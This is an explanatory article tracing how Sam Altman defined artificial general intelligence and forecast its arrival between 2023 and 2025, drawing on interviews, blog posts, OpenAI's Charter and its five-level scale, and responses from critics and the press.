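# Sam Altman on when AGI will arrive and what the term means, 2023 to 2025

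## What OpenAI meant by AGI, and Altman's early estimates, 2023 to autumn 2024

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for AI that is roughly as capable as people across most tasks. OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, has made building it a central goal. Between 2023 and 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke publicly several times about when AGI might arrive. He did not always mean the same thing by the term, so his dates are hard to interpret without the definition he was using, and he sometimes gave none.

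Altman co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit research lab in 2015 and was president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator from 2014 to 2019, according to the biography accompanying his Stanford University talk, *The Possibilities of AI* (Stanford eCorner, 2024). His statements on AGI matter because he sees OpenAI's models before the public does and helps decide what the company builds next. He also raises money for the company, which is a reason to read his optimism with some care.

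### What counted as AGI

OpenAI's founding definition of AGI, in its April 2018 Charter, was "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When this statement of principles came out, The Next Web, in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018), described the aim much more loosely as making "machines smarter than people". Under the Charter definition, a system has to outperform people, not just match them, and do so with little supervision across most paid work, much of it physical. Brookings, in *How close are we to AI that surpasses human intelligence*, tested the definition against the job site Indeed's list of the most common American jobs as of March 2023, and judged the systems of that time "nowhere near that capable".

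OpenAI put no date in the Charter ("The timeline to AGI remains uncertain"), but it promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start helping it if that rival came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The definition of AGI also mattered commercially because OpenAI's terms with Microsoft covered only technology that fell short of AGI, as VentureBeat reported in *In Davos, Sam Altman softens tone on AGI*.

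In February 2023 Altman used a shorter definition in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a post on OpenAI's website, describing AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". OpenAI used the same phrase on a page about itself, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, while the Charter definition still stood. The newer phrase doesn't require autonomy or mention work, and it doesn't specify which humans the systems are compared with. In an earlier interview, which his host at Stanford read back to him in 2024, Altman had used the median human as the comparison.

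Suppose a system writes software better than most programmers and answers questions in law or medicine about as well, but cannot run a project alone. Someone else has to divide the work, notice when the system is solving the wrong problem, and decide what to do next. This system could reasonably be called generally smarter than humans, because the phrase describes ability and doesn't address supervision. But it doesn't meet the Charter definition, because it is not highly autonomous and most jobs, including programming, consist largely of the work it leaves to someone else. Two people using these different definitions could therefore agree on what the system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

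Fortune reported in May 2024 that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had sued the company and argued that GPT-4, the model then behind ChatGPT, was already AGI. Altman accepted part of this view. At an event in Munich, he said that systems like GPT-4 would have passed for AGI to "a lot of people" ten years earlier, but that people now saw "a nice little chatbot", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says ChatGPT would have passed for an AGI*.

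In July 2024 OpenAI tried a five-level scale of progress in place of a single threshold. It showed the levels to staff on 9 July, and Bloomberg reported them two days later, according to the business news site PYMNTS. *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (Axios, 2024) gave the short definitions from an OpenAI document that Bloomberg had reproduced, and PYMNTS relayed some fuller descriptions.

| Level | Name | OpenAI's short definition | Fuller description, from PYMNTS |
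|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | "AI with conversational language" | Can interact in a conversational way |
| 2 | Reasoners | "human-level problem-solving" | Solves problems as well as a person with a doctorate |
| 3 | Agents | "systems that can take actions" | Can spend several days acting for a user |
| 4 | Innovators | "AI that can aid in invention" | Can develop innovations |
| 5 | Organizations | "AI that can do the work of an organization" | The same |

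OpenAI placed its own systems at level 1 and thought they were approaching level 2. The software-writing system described above would reach level 2 but not level 3, which is more informative than a yes or no. Still, the scale was rough. Level 4 was described both as helping a person invent something and as developing an innovation, although the first is much easier. OpenAI called the levels "a work in progress" in a post on 23 July, which Fanatical Futurist quoted in *AI and intelligence* (2024).

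The scale also did not mark where AGI begins, as Fortune (2024) pointed out in July. Axios described all five as levels of AGI, which would make an ordinary chatbot a weak form of it. *Misnaming and other issues with OpenAI's human level*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the upper levels describe superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans. Google DeepMind, OpenAI's rival, had published a scale the year before that graded systems by performance, from "emerging" through "competent" and "expert" up to "superhuman". In January 2025 remarks that appear in PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*, Altman explained OpenAI's levels as a way of getting "more specific grounding" than asking whether something is AGI.

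### From no date to "a few thousand days"

Altman did not name a date in the February 2023 post, which was also copied to the Alignment Forum as *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*. He wrote that "AGI could happen soon or far in the future", that OpenAI could not "predict exactly what will happen", and that its progress "could hit a wall". He defined AGI as "generally smarter than humans" and called the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence", so even a precise date would not have marked a sudden change.

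The post does state a preference about AGI's timing. Altman set out two unknowns: whether AGI would come soon or late, and whether the step from the first AGI to much stronger successors (the "takeoff") would be slow or fast. He wrote that many at OpenAI thought soon and slow was the safest combination. An early start would make it easier for developers to coordinate and leave less unused computing power for a new system to exploit suddenly, while a slow takeoff would give researchers more time to solve safety problems by experiment. One commenter on the Alignment Forum copy suspected a "post-hoc rationalization" of what Altman wanted to do anyway, and thought that ChatGPT had sped up the race between companies and made coordination worse. The argument is about which timing would be best, so it is not evidence that Altman expected AGI soon.

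At the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos in January 2024, Altman told a Bloomberg event that AGI could come in the "reasonably close-ish future". He said it "will change the world much less than we all think" and would also change jobs less than people think, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Washington. He had previously expected deeper changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-4 is just a preview*.

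He gave no definition in these remarks. In a separate conversation with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, he said, "I don't think anybody agrees anymore what AGI means." He predicted that the world would "freak out for two weeks" when AGI came and then go back to human things. He expected its arrival to be "surprisingly continuous", with each year's model a lot better than the last. When the editor of *The Economist* asked what AGI would do to the Microsoft deal, he answered with a favourite line, "no one knows what happens next", which he keeps on a sign above his desk, according to the World Economic Forum's *Davos 2024* (2024).

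The Davos remarks are hard to reconcile with the Charter definition. If software outperformed people at most paid work, jobs would presumably change a great deal. Slow adoption might explain the discrepancy. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, also told CNBC at Davos that AGI was coming soon, but thought companies would need "decades" to integrate it. Altman may have been thinking of a similar delay, or have meant a weaker kind of AGI. VentureBeat, which found his tone "noticeably softened", pointed to the setting. Davos is an economic meeting, and several of the board members most concerned about the dangers of AGI had just left OpenAI.

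In March 2024 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Altman when humanity would build AGI. Altman answered that he "used to love to speculate on that question" but now found it "very poorly formed", because people used "extremely different definitions". He preferred to ask when a system would be able to do some particular thing. So as not to dodge the question, he still offered a date, but he avoided calling the systems he was forecasting AGI. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, he expects "quite capable systems" to exist "by the end of this decade and possibly somewhat sooner than that". He said people in 2024 would have found such systems remarkable, but added, "Maybe we've adjusted by the time we get there."

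Pressed further, he said that a major transition in the world was "part of what AGI implies", though not one on the level of a singularity (a change so fast that nobody can see past it). GPT-4 did not meet that test, since the global economy felt no different after its launch. He also said it would be "a huge deal" when a system could significantly increase the rate of scientific discovery, but that he did not know whether this was the right definition. He did not expect the first AGI to be able to explain a unified theory of physics, or even to say whether one exists.

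In March, Altman treated a big change in the world as part of what made something AGI, which is in some tension with his remark at Davos in January that AGI would change the world less than people thought. Both statements can hold if he meant a change that is large but well short of what enthusiasts imagined. They still imply different dates, because a model can pass a test of ability as soon as it is finished but can pass a test of economic effect only later, after people have put it to use.

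Altman came closest to a plain forecast of AGI in these months when Adam Brotman and Andy Sack interviewed him for *Our AI Journey*. He put AGI at "5 years, give or take, maybe slightly longer", which means about 2029 or 2030, counting from the spring of 2024. Marketing AI Institute's *Sam Altman Says AI Will Handle “95%” of Marketing Work* drew attention to the quotation, which the mainstream press seemed to have missed.

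He sounded much less sure in his Stanford talk, which The Stanford Daily's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman talks AI development and society* (2024) dates to 24 April 2024. His host, Ravi Belani, quoted the "median human" definition and asked for a best guess or a range. Altman criticised himself, saying the definition was "too loose" and left "too much room for misinterpretation". He suggested that people really want to know when their lives and the economy will become very different, and he could imagine that coming long after the technical milestone. AI might reach the level of a PhD in every field and make researchers far more productive, yet economists might still "detect no change in global GDP growth" for years. He said this had not been his "original intuition", and concluded, "I've given up on trying to give the AGI timeline."

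He was still confident that AI would keep improving. He expected "dramatically more capable systems every year" for many years, and said "with a high degree of scientific certainty" that GPT-5 would be a lot smarter than GPT-4. Belani also asked him to picture 2030 if all went well for OpenAI. Altman described a tool "smarter than humans in many subjects" that could write a complicated program, carry out research or start a business, in a world where "the sun keeps rising" and life goes on. Many people would call such a tool AGI, but Altman did not say how likely this outcome was.

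Five months later Altman gave what became his best-known estimate, which was for superintelligence rather than AGI. In *The Intelligence Age*, an essay posted on his personal site on 23 September, Altman (2024) argued that deep learning (the method behind current AI) improves predictably as developers put more resources into it, and that this had brought superintelligence within reach. He wrote, as quoted by OODA Loop, "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days (!); it ...".

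In that sentence, Altman is confident that superintelligence will arrive, but he says only that "it is possible" within a few thousand days and that "it may take longer". "A few thousand" is also vague. Counting from 23 September 2024, 2,000 days ends in March 2030 and 3,000 days in December 2032. If "a few" can mean four, the period extends to September 2035. The more natural reading points to the early 2030s, not far from what OpenAI suggested in 2023, when it called it "conceivable" that AI would exceed expert skill in most domains "within the next ten years". That passage appears in *Openai Ceo Sam Altman Says Superintelligence Is A Few Thousand Days Away*.

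Some of this got lost in the coverage. The headline of Morris (2024), *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, adds a "just" that isn't in Altman's sentence, and the article opens with the idea that AI could become "smarter than humans" sooner than many expect. OpenAI had used almost exactly that phrase for AGI in 2023, so a reader could easily take the essay for an AGI forecast. VentureBeat's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman anticipates superintelligence soon, defends AI* said some observers were also suspicious of the timing and thought the essay might be meant to help OpenAI raise a reported $6 billion to $6.5 billion.

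The essay's estimate implies only a latest date for AGI. Superintelligence lies beyond AGI on any of OpenAI's definitions, so if it arrived in 2030 or 2032, AGI would have to arrive by then too. How much earlier depends on how long it takes to get from AGI to superintelligence, and Altman had written in February 2023 that this could be "slow or fast".

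## The claims of November 2024 to January 2025

From 8 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, Altman made five statements about AGI that the press reported. Only one gives a period in which he expected AGI to arrive. Another was probably not a forecast, although some people took it as a prediction of AGI in 2025.

### An answer about 2025

On 8 November 2024, Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that Altman used to lead, released a video interview with him, *How To Build The Future*. At the end, Garry Tan, who runs the accelerator, asked him, "What are you excited about in 2025? What's to come?" According to Futurism, Altman immediately answered "AGI", said he was excited for that, and then said he was expecting a child, which excited him more than anything ever had. A clip was on X the day the interview came out, with a caption stating that Altman "says AGI is coming in 2025".

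An automatic transcript leaves a little doubt about whether Altman or Tan said "AGI." It has no speaker labels and reads "AGI? Yeah. Excited for that," so Tan could have suggested AGI and Altman could have agreed. But Futurism and the clip's caption both attribute the word to Altman, and accounts from people who heard the exchange are better evidence than the transcript's question mark.

Altman may have meant that AGI would arrive by the end of 2025, but he didn't say what he would count as AGI. Earlier in the interview he had called it a "badly overloaded word" that people used for "all kinds of different things". He didn't hedge his answer, which made it easy to quote.

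Much of the interview counts against this reading. When Tan asked how OpenAI worked now, Altman said that for the first time he felt "we actually know what to do". But he thought that building AGI would "still take a huge amount of work" and that there were "some known unknowns", and he added that "it'll take a while, it'll be hard". Someone who expected AGI within fourteen months could call that "a while", but it would be an odd description.

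Altman was excited about how quickly AI was moving up OpenAI's five levels. He thought that o1, the company's new reasoning model, had reached level 2, and he expected level 3 (agents) "faster than people expect". He had thought that level 4, where systems innovate, would require new ideas, but a hackathon demonstration had made him more hopeful. The start-up Camfer had used o1 to improve an airfoil design step by step, from one that wouldn't fly to one with a competitive amount of lift. So "AGI" may have been shorthand for the progress he expected in 2025, in which case the claim would come true if AI systems moved clearly closer to AGI that year.

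Altman may instead have been giving a light answer, in which case he made no prediction to check. Tan had asked what excited him, not what would happen. After saying "AGI", Altman repeated the question to himself and talked about his family. Futurism found him "almost flippant" but still took him to be suggesting that AGI would arrive within the next calendar year.

Both weaker readings fit his other remarks that autumn. A few days earlier, he had told the podcaster Harry Stebbings that in five years people would say "the AGI moment came and went", as Futurism also reported. That remark is equally compatible with AGI in 2025 or 2028. When Tan brought up the forecast from *The Intelligence Age* that superintelligence might be a few thousand days away, Altman replied, "Maybe. I mean, that's our hope, our guess, whatever." He talked about progress continuing for another "three or six or nine"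 years, which extends the forecast to late 2033.

Altman doesn't seem to have explained the answer afterwards. The closest he came was a post on 20 January 2025 in which he denied that OpenAI had built AGI but didn't mention the interview.

### Sooner, but mattering less

On 4 December 2024, Andrew Ross Sorkin of The New York Times interviewed Altman on stage in New York for DealBook Summit's *Sam Altman on the Future of A.I. and Society* (2024). According to Video Highlight's *The Next Frontier*, a summary of the recording, they had been discussing OpenAI's sometimes tense partnership with Microsoft and how reaching AGI would affect the deal. Altman then guessed that "we will hit AGI sooner than most people in the world think" and that "it will matter much less".

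He then separated AGI from superintelligence more sharply than he had before. After AGI, he said, "the world mostly goes on in mostly the same way", with faster growth, followed by "a long continuation from what we call AGI to what we call superintelligence". He also said that many of the safety concerns OpenAI and others had raised wouldn't arise "at the AGI moment". He presumably expected them later, as systems approached superintelligence.

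He called this a guess, and the part about timing is hard to check because nobody knows when most people in the world expect AGI. The closest comparison is a survey, cited by Time, of more than 2,700 AI researchers, who collectively saw a 10% chance that AI would be able to outperform humans on most tasks by 2027. AGI by then would be sooner than most of these experts thought likely, but the public's views may be quite different.

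Altman did explain the other half of his guess. He expected economic disruption to take longer than people think because "there's a lot of inertia in society", a reason he had not given when he made a similar prediction at Davos in January 2024. He said that "maybe not that much changes" in the first couple of years and "then maybe a lot changes". The prediction would come true if a system that people accepted as AGI made little difference for its first two years or so, but many people would take the lack of change as a sign that the system wasn't AGI.

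In *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*, an article for the technology site The Verge, Heath accused Altman of defining AGI in a way that made it easier to achieve. Heath argued that OpenAI's leaders now seemed to use "superintelligence" for what they used to call AGI. OpenAI had once said that AGI could "elevate humanity", but Altman was now describing something that most people might barely notice. Heath added that The Verge had heard of a plan to combine OpenAI's language models and declare the result AGI.

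Heath also pointed to a motive. OpenAI's deal with Microsoft contained what amounted to "an escape hatch" if OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, and this didn't require superintelligence. A weaker definition of AGI could therefore let OpenAI stop sharing its profits sooner.

The motive is less convincing than it looks, because the contract reportedly had its own test for AGI. A system had to be able to generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion, according to Time. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year and didn't expect its first profit until 2029. Its board reportedly had "reasonable discretion" over declaring AGI, which left some room for judgement, but Altman's playing down AGI at a conference couldn't change the profit threshold.

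Heath has a better case on the definition itself. The distinction between AGI and superintelligence wasn't new, since Altman had written in February 2023 about much stronger successors to the first AGI. But OpenAI also said then that AGI could increase abundance, turbocharge the economy and help to discover new scientific knowledge. A month after the DealBook Summit, Altman again promised abundance and faster scientific discovery, this time from superintelligence.

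### A method without a date

In *Reflections*, a post on his personal blog that VentureBeat (2025) dates to 5 January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". The post marked ChatGPT's second birthday, and he thanked the journalist Josh Tyrangiel for "sort of prompting" him. Altman also wrote that in 2025 the first AI agents may "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies".

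The sentence about AGI has no date in it. Altman was claiming that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, but not that it knew how long the work would take. His claim would prove true if OpenAI eventually built AGI by roughly the route it had in mind in January 2025, whether that took two years or ten. He would be wrong if AGI needed a major idea that OpenAI didn't yet have.

Altman didn't describe the route to AGI in the post, but he gave some idea of it in the November interview. He recalled an early plan, written on a flip chart, to train one big model on unlabelled data and then "solve" reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. He called OpenAI's research and infrastructure paths "fairly clear". But he also said that the company had been "humbled and badly wrong" many times, including about how AGI would go, which is a good reason to be cautious about its confidence.

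The claim was bolder than in November. "We basically know what to go do" had become "confident we know how", and Altman no longer mentioned the huge amount of work or the known unknowns in that sentence. He was somewhat cautious elsewhere in the post, writing that there was "still so much we don't know" and that he expected more twists and turns. The headline of The Verge's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says ‘we know how to build AGI’* left out both his caution and the words "as we have traditionally understood it", though the article itself included the phrase.

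Altman didn't say which traditional understanding of AGI he meant, and journalists used different definitions. VentureBeat used OpenAI's 2023 definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", while Time used the one in OpenAI's Charter. The claim to know how to build AGI is much bigger under the Charter definition, because it includes knowing how to make a system work on its own.

The sentence about agents does have a date, and it is more modest. "May" allows for nothing happening, and "first" means a handful of agents would be enough. Still, Altman set two conditions. Agents would have to do something like a worker's job and noticeably change what companies produce. A company merely trying out an agent in 2025 would not meet the second condition.

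Some readers saw a stronger forecast in this. In *OpenAI #10*, Zvi Mowshowitz read OpenAI as predicting AI workers "in earnest this year, with full AGI not far in the future" and superintelligence shortly after. Altman had written only that he was "pretty confident" that everyone would "see what we see" in the next few years. Mowshowitz also objected that Altman claimed to know how to build AGI but had said very little about its dangers, beyond his view that gradual release is the best way to make AI safe.

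The most detailed reply came from the cognitive scientist and frequent OpenAI critic Gary Marcus. His first response was a parody, in which OpenAI was "confident that we can spin bullshit at unprecedented levels", as eDiscovery Today's *Sam Altman is Confident* (2025) reported. The argument followed. Marcus, in *Sam Altman thinks that AGI is basically a solved problem*, listed weaknesses of language models that he had been pointing out for years:

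- They did well on problems similar to their training data and became unreliable on unfamiliar ones. On problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, o1's results fell by 30% after minor changes such as different variable names.
- Their common sense was still "dodgy", and they still made things up, including sources.
- o1's best results might depend on large amounts of artificial training data, which developers can produce for mathematics but not so easily for open-ended work.
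- OpenAI had not published a clean test of how its next model, o3, coped with unfamiliar kinds of problem.

Marcus thought none of these problems had a "principled solution". If the known method can't fix them, Altman was wrong to claim that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. But the list shows only that the models of January 2025 weren't AGI, which Altman hadn't disputed. The two men disagreed about whether more of the same training would remove the weaknesses, and neither had proof. Marcus conceded that he wasn't "absolutely 100% certain" that AGI was out of sight.

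Other critics mostly attacked Altman's credibility. The public relations manager and writer Ed Zitron told journalists to stop printing everything Altman said as if it were true, and Benjamin Riley, who had worked at a bank that had Enron as a client, compared OpenAI to the failed energy company, according to VentureBeat. Mustafa Suleyman, who ran the AI division of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, thought it was so uncertain whether AGI was possible on current hardware that categorical declarations felt "ungrounded", Time reported.

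### "Probably" by January 2029

The blog post gave no date, but an interview with Tyrangiel for Bloomberg (2025), published the same day, included one. Altman was explaining his $1 million donation to Donald Trump's inaugural fund, as *Sam Altman says Elon Musk won’t abuse his political power* (Hetzner, 2025) reported. He said that AI needed to "transcend any political issues", and then, "I think AGI will probably get developed during this president's term", adding that "getting that right seems really important".

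The deadline for this forecast is 20 January 2029, when Trump's term ends. "Probably" suggests a chance of more than half, and "get developed" seems to cover any company, not only OpenAI. The forecast also doesn't require the developer to release the system, so it would still be right if AGI existed only inside a laboratory by then.

The date was not a big change for Altman, whose spring 2024 estimate of about five years had already pointed to 2029 or 2030. It was not especially early for the industry either. According to Time, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had both said that AI might outsmart humans by 2026. The forecast is also hard to reconcile with a firm belief that AGI would arrive in 2025. If Altman had believed that in November, he would be unlikely to have said only "probably" by 2029 in an interview that took place before OpenAI announced o3 in December.

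Altman was much less clear about what would count as AGI than about the deadline. In the same interview, he asked whether a system would have to match "the best people in the field" or only the 98th percentile, and how autonomous it would have to be. Keegan (2025), in *Altman*, quotes his answer: "I don't have deep, precise answers there yet". His rough test was whether a company could hire an AI as a remote worker and have it do the job of "a great software engineer". If so, he thought many people would say "OK, that's AGI-ish".

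A program that only writes excellent code on request would fail this test, because it could not do an employee's job. But the test covers one occupation, while the definition in OpenAI's Charter covers most paid work. If a company could hire an AI engineer in 2028 and still had no AI that could do the jobs of its lawyers or electricians, Altman's forecast would be right by his rough test but wrong by the Charter definition. He also said "AGI-ish" and left the verdict to "a lot of people", so he never fully committed to the test.

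Altman acknowledged in the interview that AGI had "become a very sloppy term" and that "you can find people that would call each of those AGI", meaning each of OpenAI's five levels. Anyone who would accept a chatbot as AGI could say that his forecast had come true before he made it, while someone who insisted on level 5, AI that can do the work of a whole organization, would be waiting for something far harder to achieve.

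PYMNTS headlined its report on the interview with the claim that OpenAI's new model "Passes AGI Threshold". The headline shows how easily the meaning of "AGI" shifts, because Altman had been talking about the ARC-AGI challenge, a test designed to reward reasoning over memorised training data. Its organisers had told him that they would consider a score of 85% a pass, and OpenAI's system had scored 87.5%. He called the challenge "a North Star toward AGI", which suggests that he saw it as a guide toward AGI rather than as AGI itself.

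Altman seems to have made the forecast more firmly in private. Shortly before the inauguration, he told Trump in a 25-minute phone call that the tech industry would achieve AGI during his administration, according to three people familiar with the call cited in a report carried by The Japan Times (2025). The report doesn't include a "probably", though people retelling the conversation could easily have dropped it. Altman also told Trump that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had completed a $100 billion deal to build data centres so that America would reach AGI before its Chinese competitors. Predicting AGI within Trump's term made that pitch more attractive.

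### Lowering expectations

By the middle of January, some of OpenAI's followers on X believed that the company had secretly built AGI. OpenAI staff had encouraged them. VentureBeat reported that on 3 January the OpenAI researcher Stephen McAleer posted that he missed doing research "back when we didn't know how to create superintelligence". The writer Gwern Branwen then suggested that OpenAI might have "broken out", because its reasoning models could produce the data needed to train better ones and might soon automate AI research. According to Marcus, one influencer claimed that Altman had called an emergency meeting and that AGI was "weeks not years" away.

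Altman replied on 20 January. "Twitter hype is out of control again," he wrote. "We are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it." He said that OpenAI had some "cool stuff" coming but told people to cut their expectations "100x" (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*). Three days earlier, his colleague Noam Brown had posted that "plenty of unsolved research problems remain" and that OpenAI had not achieved superintelligence.

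This is the plainest of the five statements. Altman did not hedge, and the statement would be false only if OpenAI already had AGI on 20 January or released it in February. He again gave no definition of AGI. Nolan described it as AI that can learn and perform any intellectual task a human can, and no OpenAI model of the time came close to that.

Marcus thought that Altman had walked back the claim in the blog post two weeks earlier, and repeated his own prediction that there would be no AGI in 2025. Altman had tempered some of the excitement that he and his staff had helped to create, but he hadn't withdrawn any claim. He could know how to build AGI, not have built it yet, and still expect someone to do so before January 2029. He ruled out a release in February 2025 but left the rest of the year open.

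## 2025: from new definitions of AGI to dropping the term

In February 2025, about three weeks after denying that OpenAI had built AGI, Altman published a new definition of it in *Three Observations*, an essay on his blog. He called AGI "a weakly defined term" and said that OpenAI generally meant "a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields". He gave the same definition to a US Senate committee on 8 May (Altman, 2025, *Testimony of Sam Altman*).

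### A definition with no finish line

The new definition is easier to meet than the one in OpenAI's Charter, which requires a system to work on its own and outperform people at most paid work. The new one requires only human-level performance on "increasingly complex" problems in many fields. It also sets no clear threshold, because Altman didn't say how complex the problems had to get or how many fields were enough.

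Altman's main example was a future software agent that could do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience at a top company can do, on tasks lasting up to a couple of days. It would need "lots of human supervision and direction" and would be "surprisingly bad" at some things. He asked readers to imagine a million of these agents, and others like them in every field of knowledge work. He didn't say that these agents would be AGI, but they would probably satisfy his February definition. They wouldn't satisfy the Charter definition, because they wouldn't be highly autonomous. They would also be less capable than the "great software engineer" he had used as a rough test in January.

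The essay's title refers to three claims about the economics of AI. Altman wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each equal gain requires multiplying the resources by the same factor. If going from $1 billion to $10 billion buys one step, the next step takes $100 billion. He thought this was still worth paying for, because the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year and each further step is worth far more to society than the last. None of these claims involves a threshold, so if they are right, AI improves smoothly and AGI is a label people attach to some point along the way.

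Altman said much the same on 2 June at a conference held by the data company Snowflake. *Slow-Walking AI Hazardous to CEO Health, Warns OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (Evans, 2025) quotes him as saying, "I think mostly the question of what AGI is doesn't matter." He added that people define the term differently and that "the same person often will define it differently", as he had done himself. He said the important thing was that the progress of the past five years should continue for at least another five.

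In Evans's version, Altman also said that whether people declared "the AGI victory in 2025 or 2026 or 2028", and superintelligence in 2028, 2030 or 2032, was "way less important" than the "shockingly smooth" exponential curve that progress was following. AI Magazine (2025) gives the same sentence without 2025. In both versions, Altman's point was that the choice of year is unimportant, and "declare" makes the date depend on when people decide to use the word, so this isn't a forecast. Still, he presumably picked years that he found plausible, and all the AGI years fall before January 2029, the deadline in his Bloomberg forecast.

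Then he offered his own test. He said a system that could discover new science autonomously, or help people so much that the world's rate of scientific discovery "quadruples or something like that", would "satisfy any test I could imagine for an AGI". In March 2024 he had been unsure whether speeding up science was the right definition, but now he gave a rough number for it. Passing this test is sufficient for AGI but not necessary, so a system that failed might still count. The test would also be hard to apply, because there is no agreed way to measure the world's rate of discovery. Counting papers rewards quantity, and the importance of a discovery can take decades to become clear.

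Altman made a more modest claim about science at the same event. He bet that in 2026 agents would start to help people discover new knowledge, "in some limited cases, at least in some small ways".

### GPT-5 and "not a super useful term"

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. At a press conference before the launch, Altman called it "clearly a model that is generally intelligent" but said that, as most people define AGI, it was still missing "something quite important, or many things quite important". Business Insider reported these remarks, and Windows Central repeated them in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman*. He singled out the fact that GPT-5 doesn't keep learning from new things it finds once people are using it.

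A language model of this kind stops learning when its training ends. It can use what someone types during a conversation, but the conversation doesn't change the model. If a user corrects a mistake, the model can make the same mistake with the next user. People get better at a new job over months, and a system that can't do this will struggle to replace them, even if it is very capable on its first day.

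None of OpenAI's published definitions mentioned continuous learning. Someone could reasonably have argued that GPT-5 was already AGI under the definition Altman had used in February and May, but he chose a stricter standard. That counts against Heath's accusation in December 2024 that he was lowering the bar. Altman also had a reason to choose a looser standard. According to Windows Central, a report had suggested that OpenAI might declare AGI early to get out of its deal with Microsoft, and Windows Central's reporter had expected the announcement to come with GPT-5.

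In the same week, Altman was asked on the television programme "Squawk Box" whether GPT-5 brought the world any closer to AGI. "I think it's not a super useful term," he replied (CNBC, 2025). He said that companies and individuals used several definitions, and that one of them, AI that can do "a significant amount of the work in the world", was problematic because the nature of work keeps changing. He concluded that "it doesn't really matter" and that people would rely on steadily improving models for more and more things.

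His point about work also applies to the Charter definition. If AI learns to do most of the paid work that existed in 2018 and people move into jobs it can't do, those new jobs may make up most of the economically valuable work, so the AI still wouldn't qualify as AGI. A simple remedy is to fix the list of jobs at a particular date, much as Brookings had done.

GPT-5 had a poor reception. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, told CNBC that it was "incremental, not revolutionary". Altman later admitted that OpenAI had "totally screwed up" the launch (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*). Complaints about the model's colder personality prompted that admission and led OpenAI to bring back an older model, GPT-4o.

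### New targets

Altman increasingly talked about superintelligence instead. In September 2025 he told the German newspaper Die Welt that "in another couple of years" it would become very plausible for AI to make scientific discoveries "that humans cannot make on their own", and that this would start to feel like superintelligence to him (Fortune, 2025). In June he had said that discovering new science autonomously would be enough for AGI, so the difference between the two terms now seemed to be whether people could have made the discovery themselves. It is difficult to prove that they couldn't have. Altman also didn't always distinguish between the terms. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, from October, he described OpenAI's aim as building "very capable AI, AGI, superintelligence".

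On 28 October 2025, OpenAI set its most concrete targets. It aimed to have an AI system that could work as a research intern by September 2026, and an automated AI researcher, able to deliver larger research projects on its own, by March 2028. Altman said OpenAI might completely fail to meet them. He had hinted at the idea of an automated researcher in June, when the moderator at Snowflake's conference asked what he would do with a thousand times more computing power. He said he would have the AI "work super hard on AI research" to build a much better model, then ask that model what to do with the computing power.

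These goals are easier to check than Altman's forecasts about AGI. Each has a target month and covers one job that OpenAI's own staff do, so the company can give a system the kind of project it would give an intern and judge the result. The goals also apply only to OpenAI, whereas his January 2029 forecast covers every developer. The intern is due 18 months before the researcher, so a delay would be visible early.

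These targets are not precise, though. Interns' work ranges from tidying up data to running their own experiments, and OpenAI didn't say how large a "larger" project is. Much of the evidence would also stay inside the company, which would be judging its own results. Outsiders would need to know how long the projects lasted, how much people helped the system and whether other researchers found the results useful. Even a clear success in 2028 wouldn't settle whether OpenAI had AGI under the Charter definition, because AI research is a tiny part of the world's work.

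In an interview with Alex Kantrowitz for the Big Technology podcast, published on 18 December as *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s Plan to Win* (Kantrowitz, 2025), Altman suggested a way to retire the old term. "My proposal is that we agree that you know AGI kinda went whooshing by," he said, as quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*. He said it hadn't changed the world that much, or would only do so in the long term, "but okay, fine, we built AGIs". He also described a "fuzzy period" in which some people thought this had already happened.

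This was a proposal about how to use a word, not quite a claim that OpenAI had passed some test. Altman justified it by saying "we never defined that", which is wrong if he meant OpenAI, because the company had published a definition in 2018 and he had given others in 2023 and 2025. He may have meant that none of them was exact enough, since he also called the term "very under-defined", according to Hiner's *Altman on OpenAI's IPO, jobs, AGI and GPT-6*.

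Four months earlier, Altman had said that GPT-5 was missing something important. OpenAI had released better models since then, but The AI Corner's *Sam Altman on Where AI Is Actually Going*, a loose summary of his views, still lists continuous learning among the things they lacked. If that is right, his standard had changed more than the technology, and Heath's accusation fits December 2025 much better than August. In November 2024 Altman had predicted that in five years people would say that the AGI moment "came and went", and he was saying it himself 13 months later.

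He then offered a "candidate definition" of superintelligence. A system would qualify if it could do a better job as President of the United States, chief executive of a major company or head of a very large laboratory than any person could, even one using AI. The last condition is demanding because the system would have to be so good that a person's help added nothing. Chess computers, for example, could beat the world champion at a time when a strong player working with a computer could still improve on its play.

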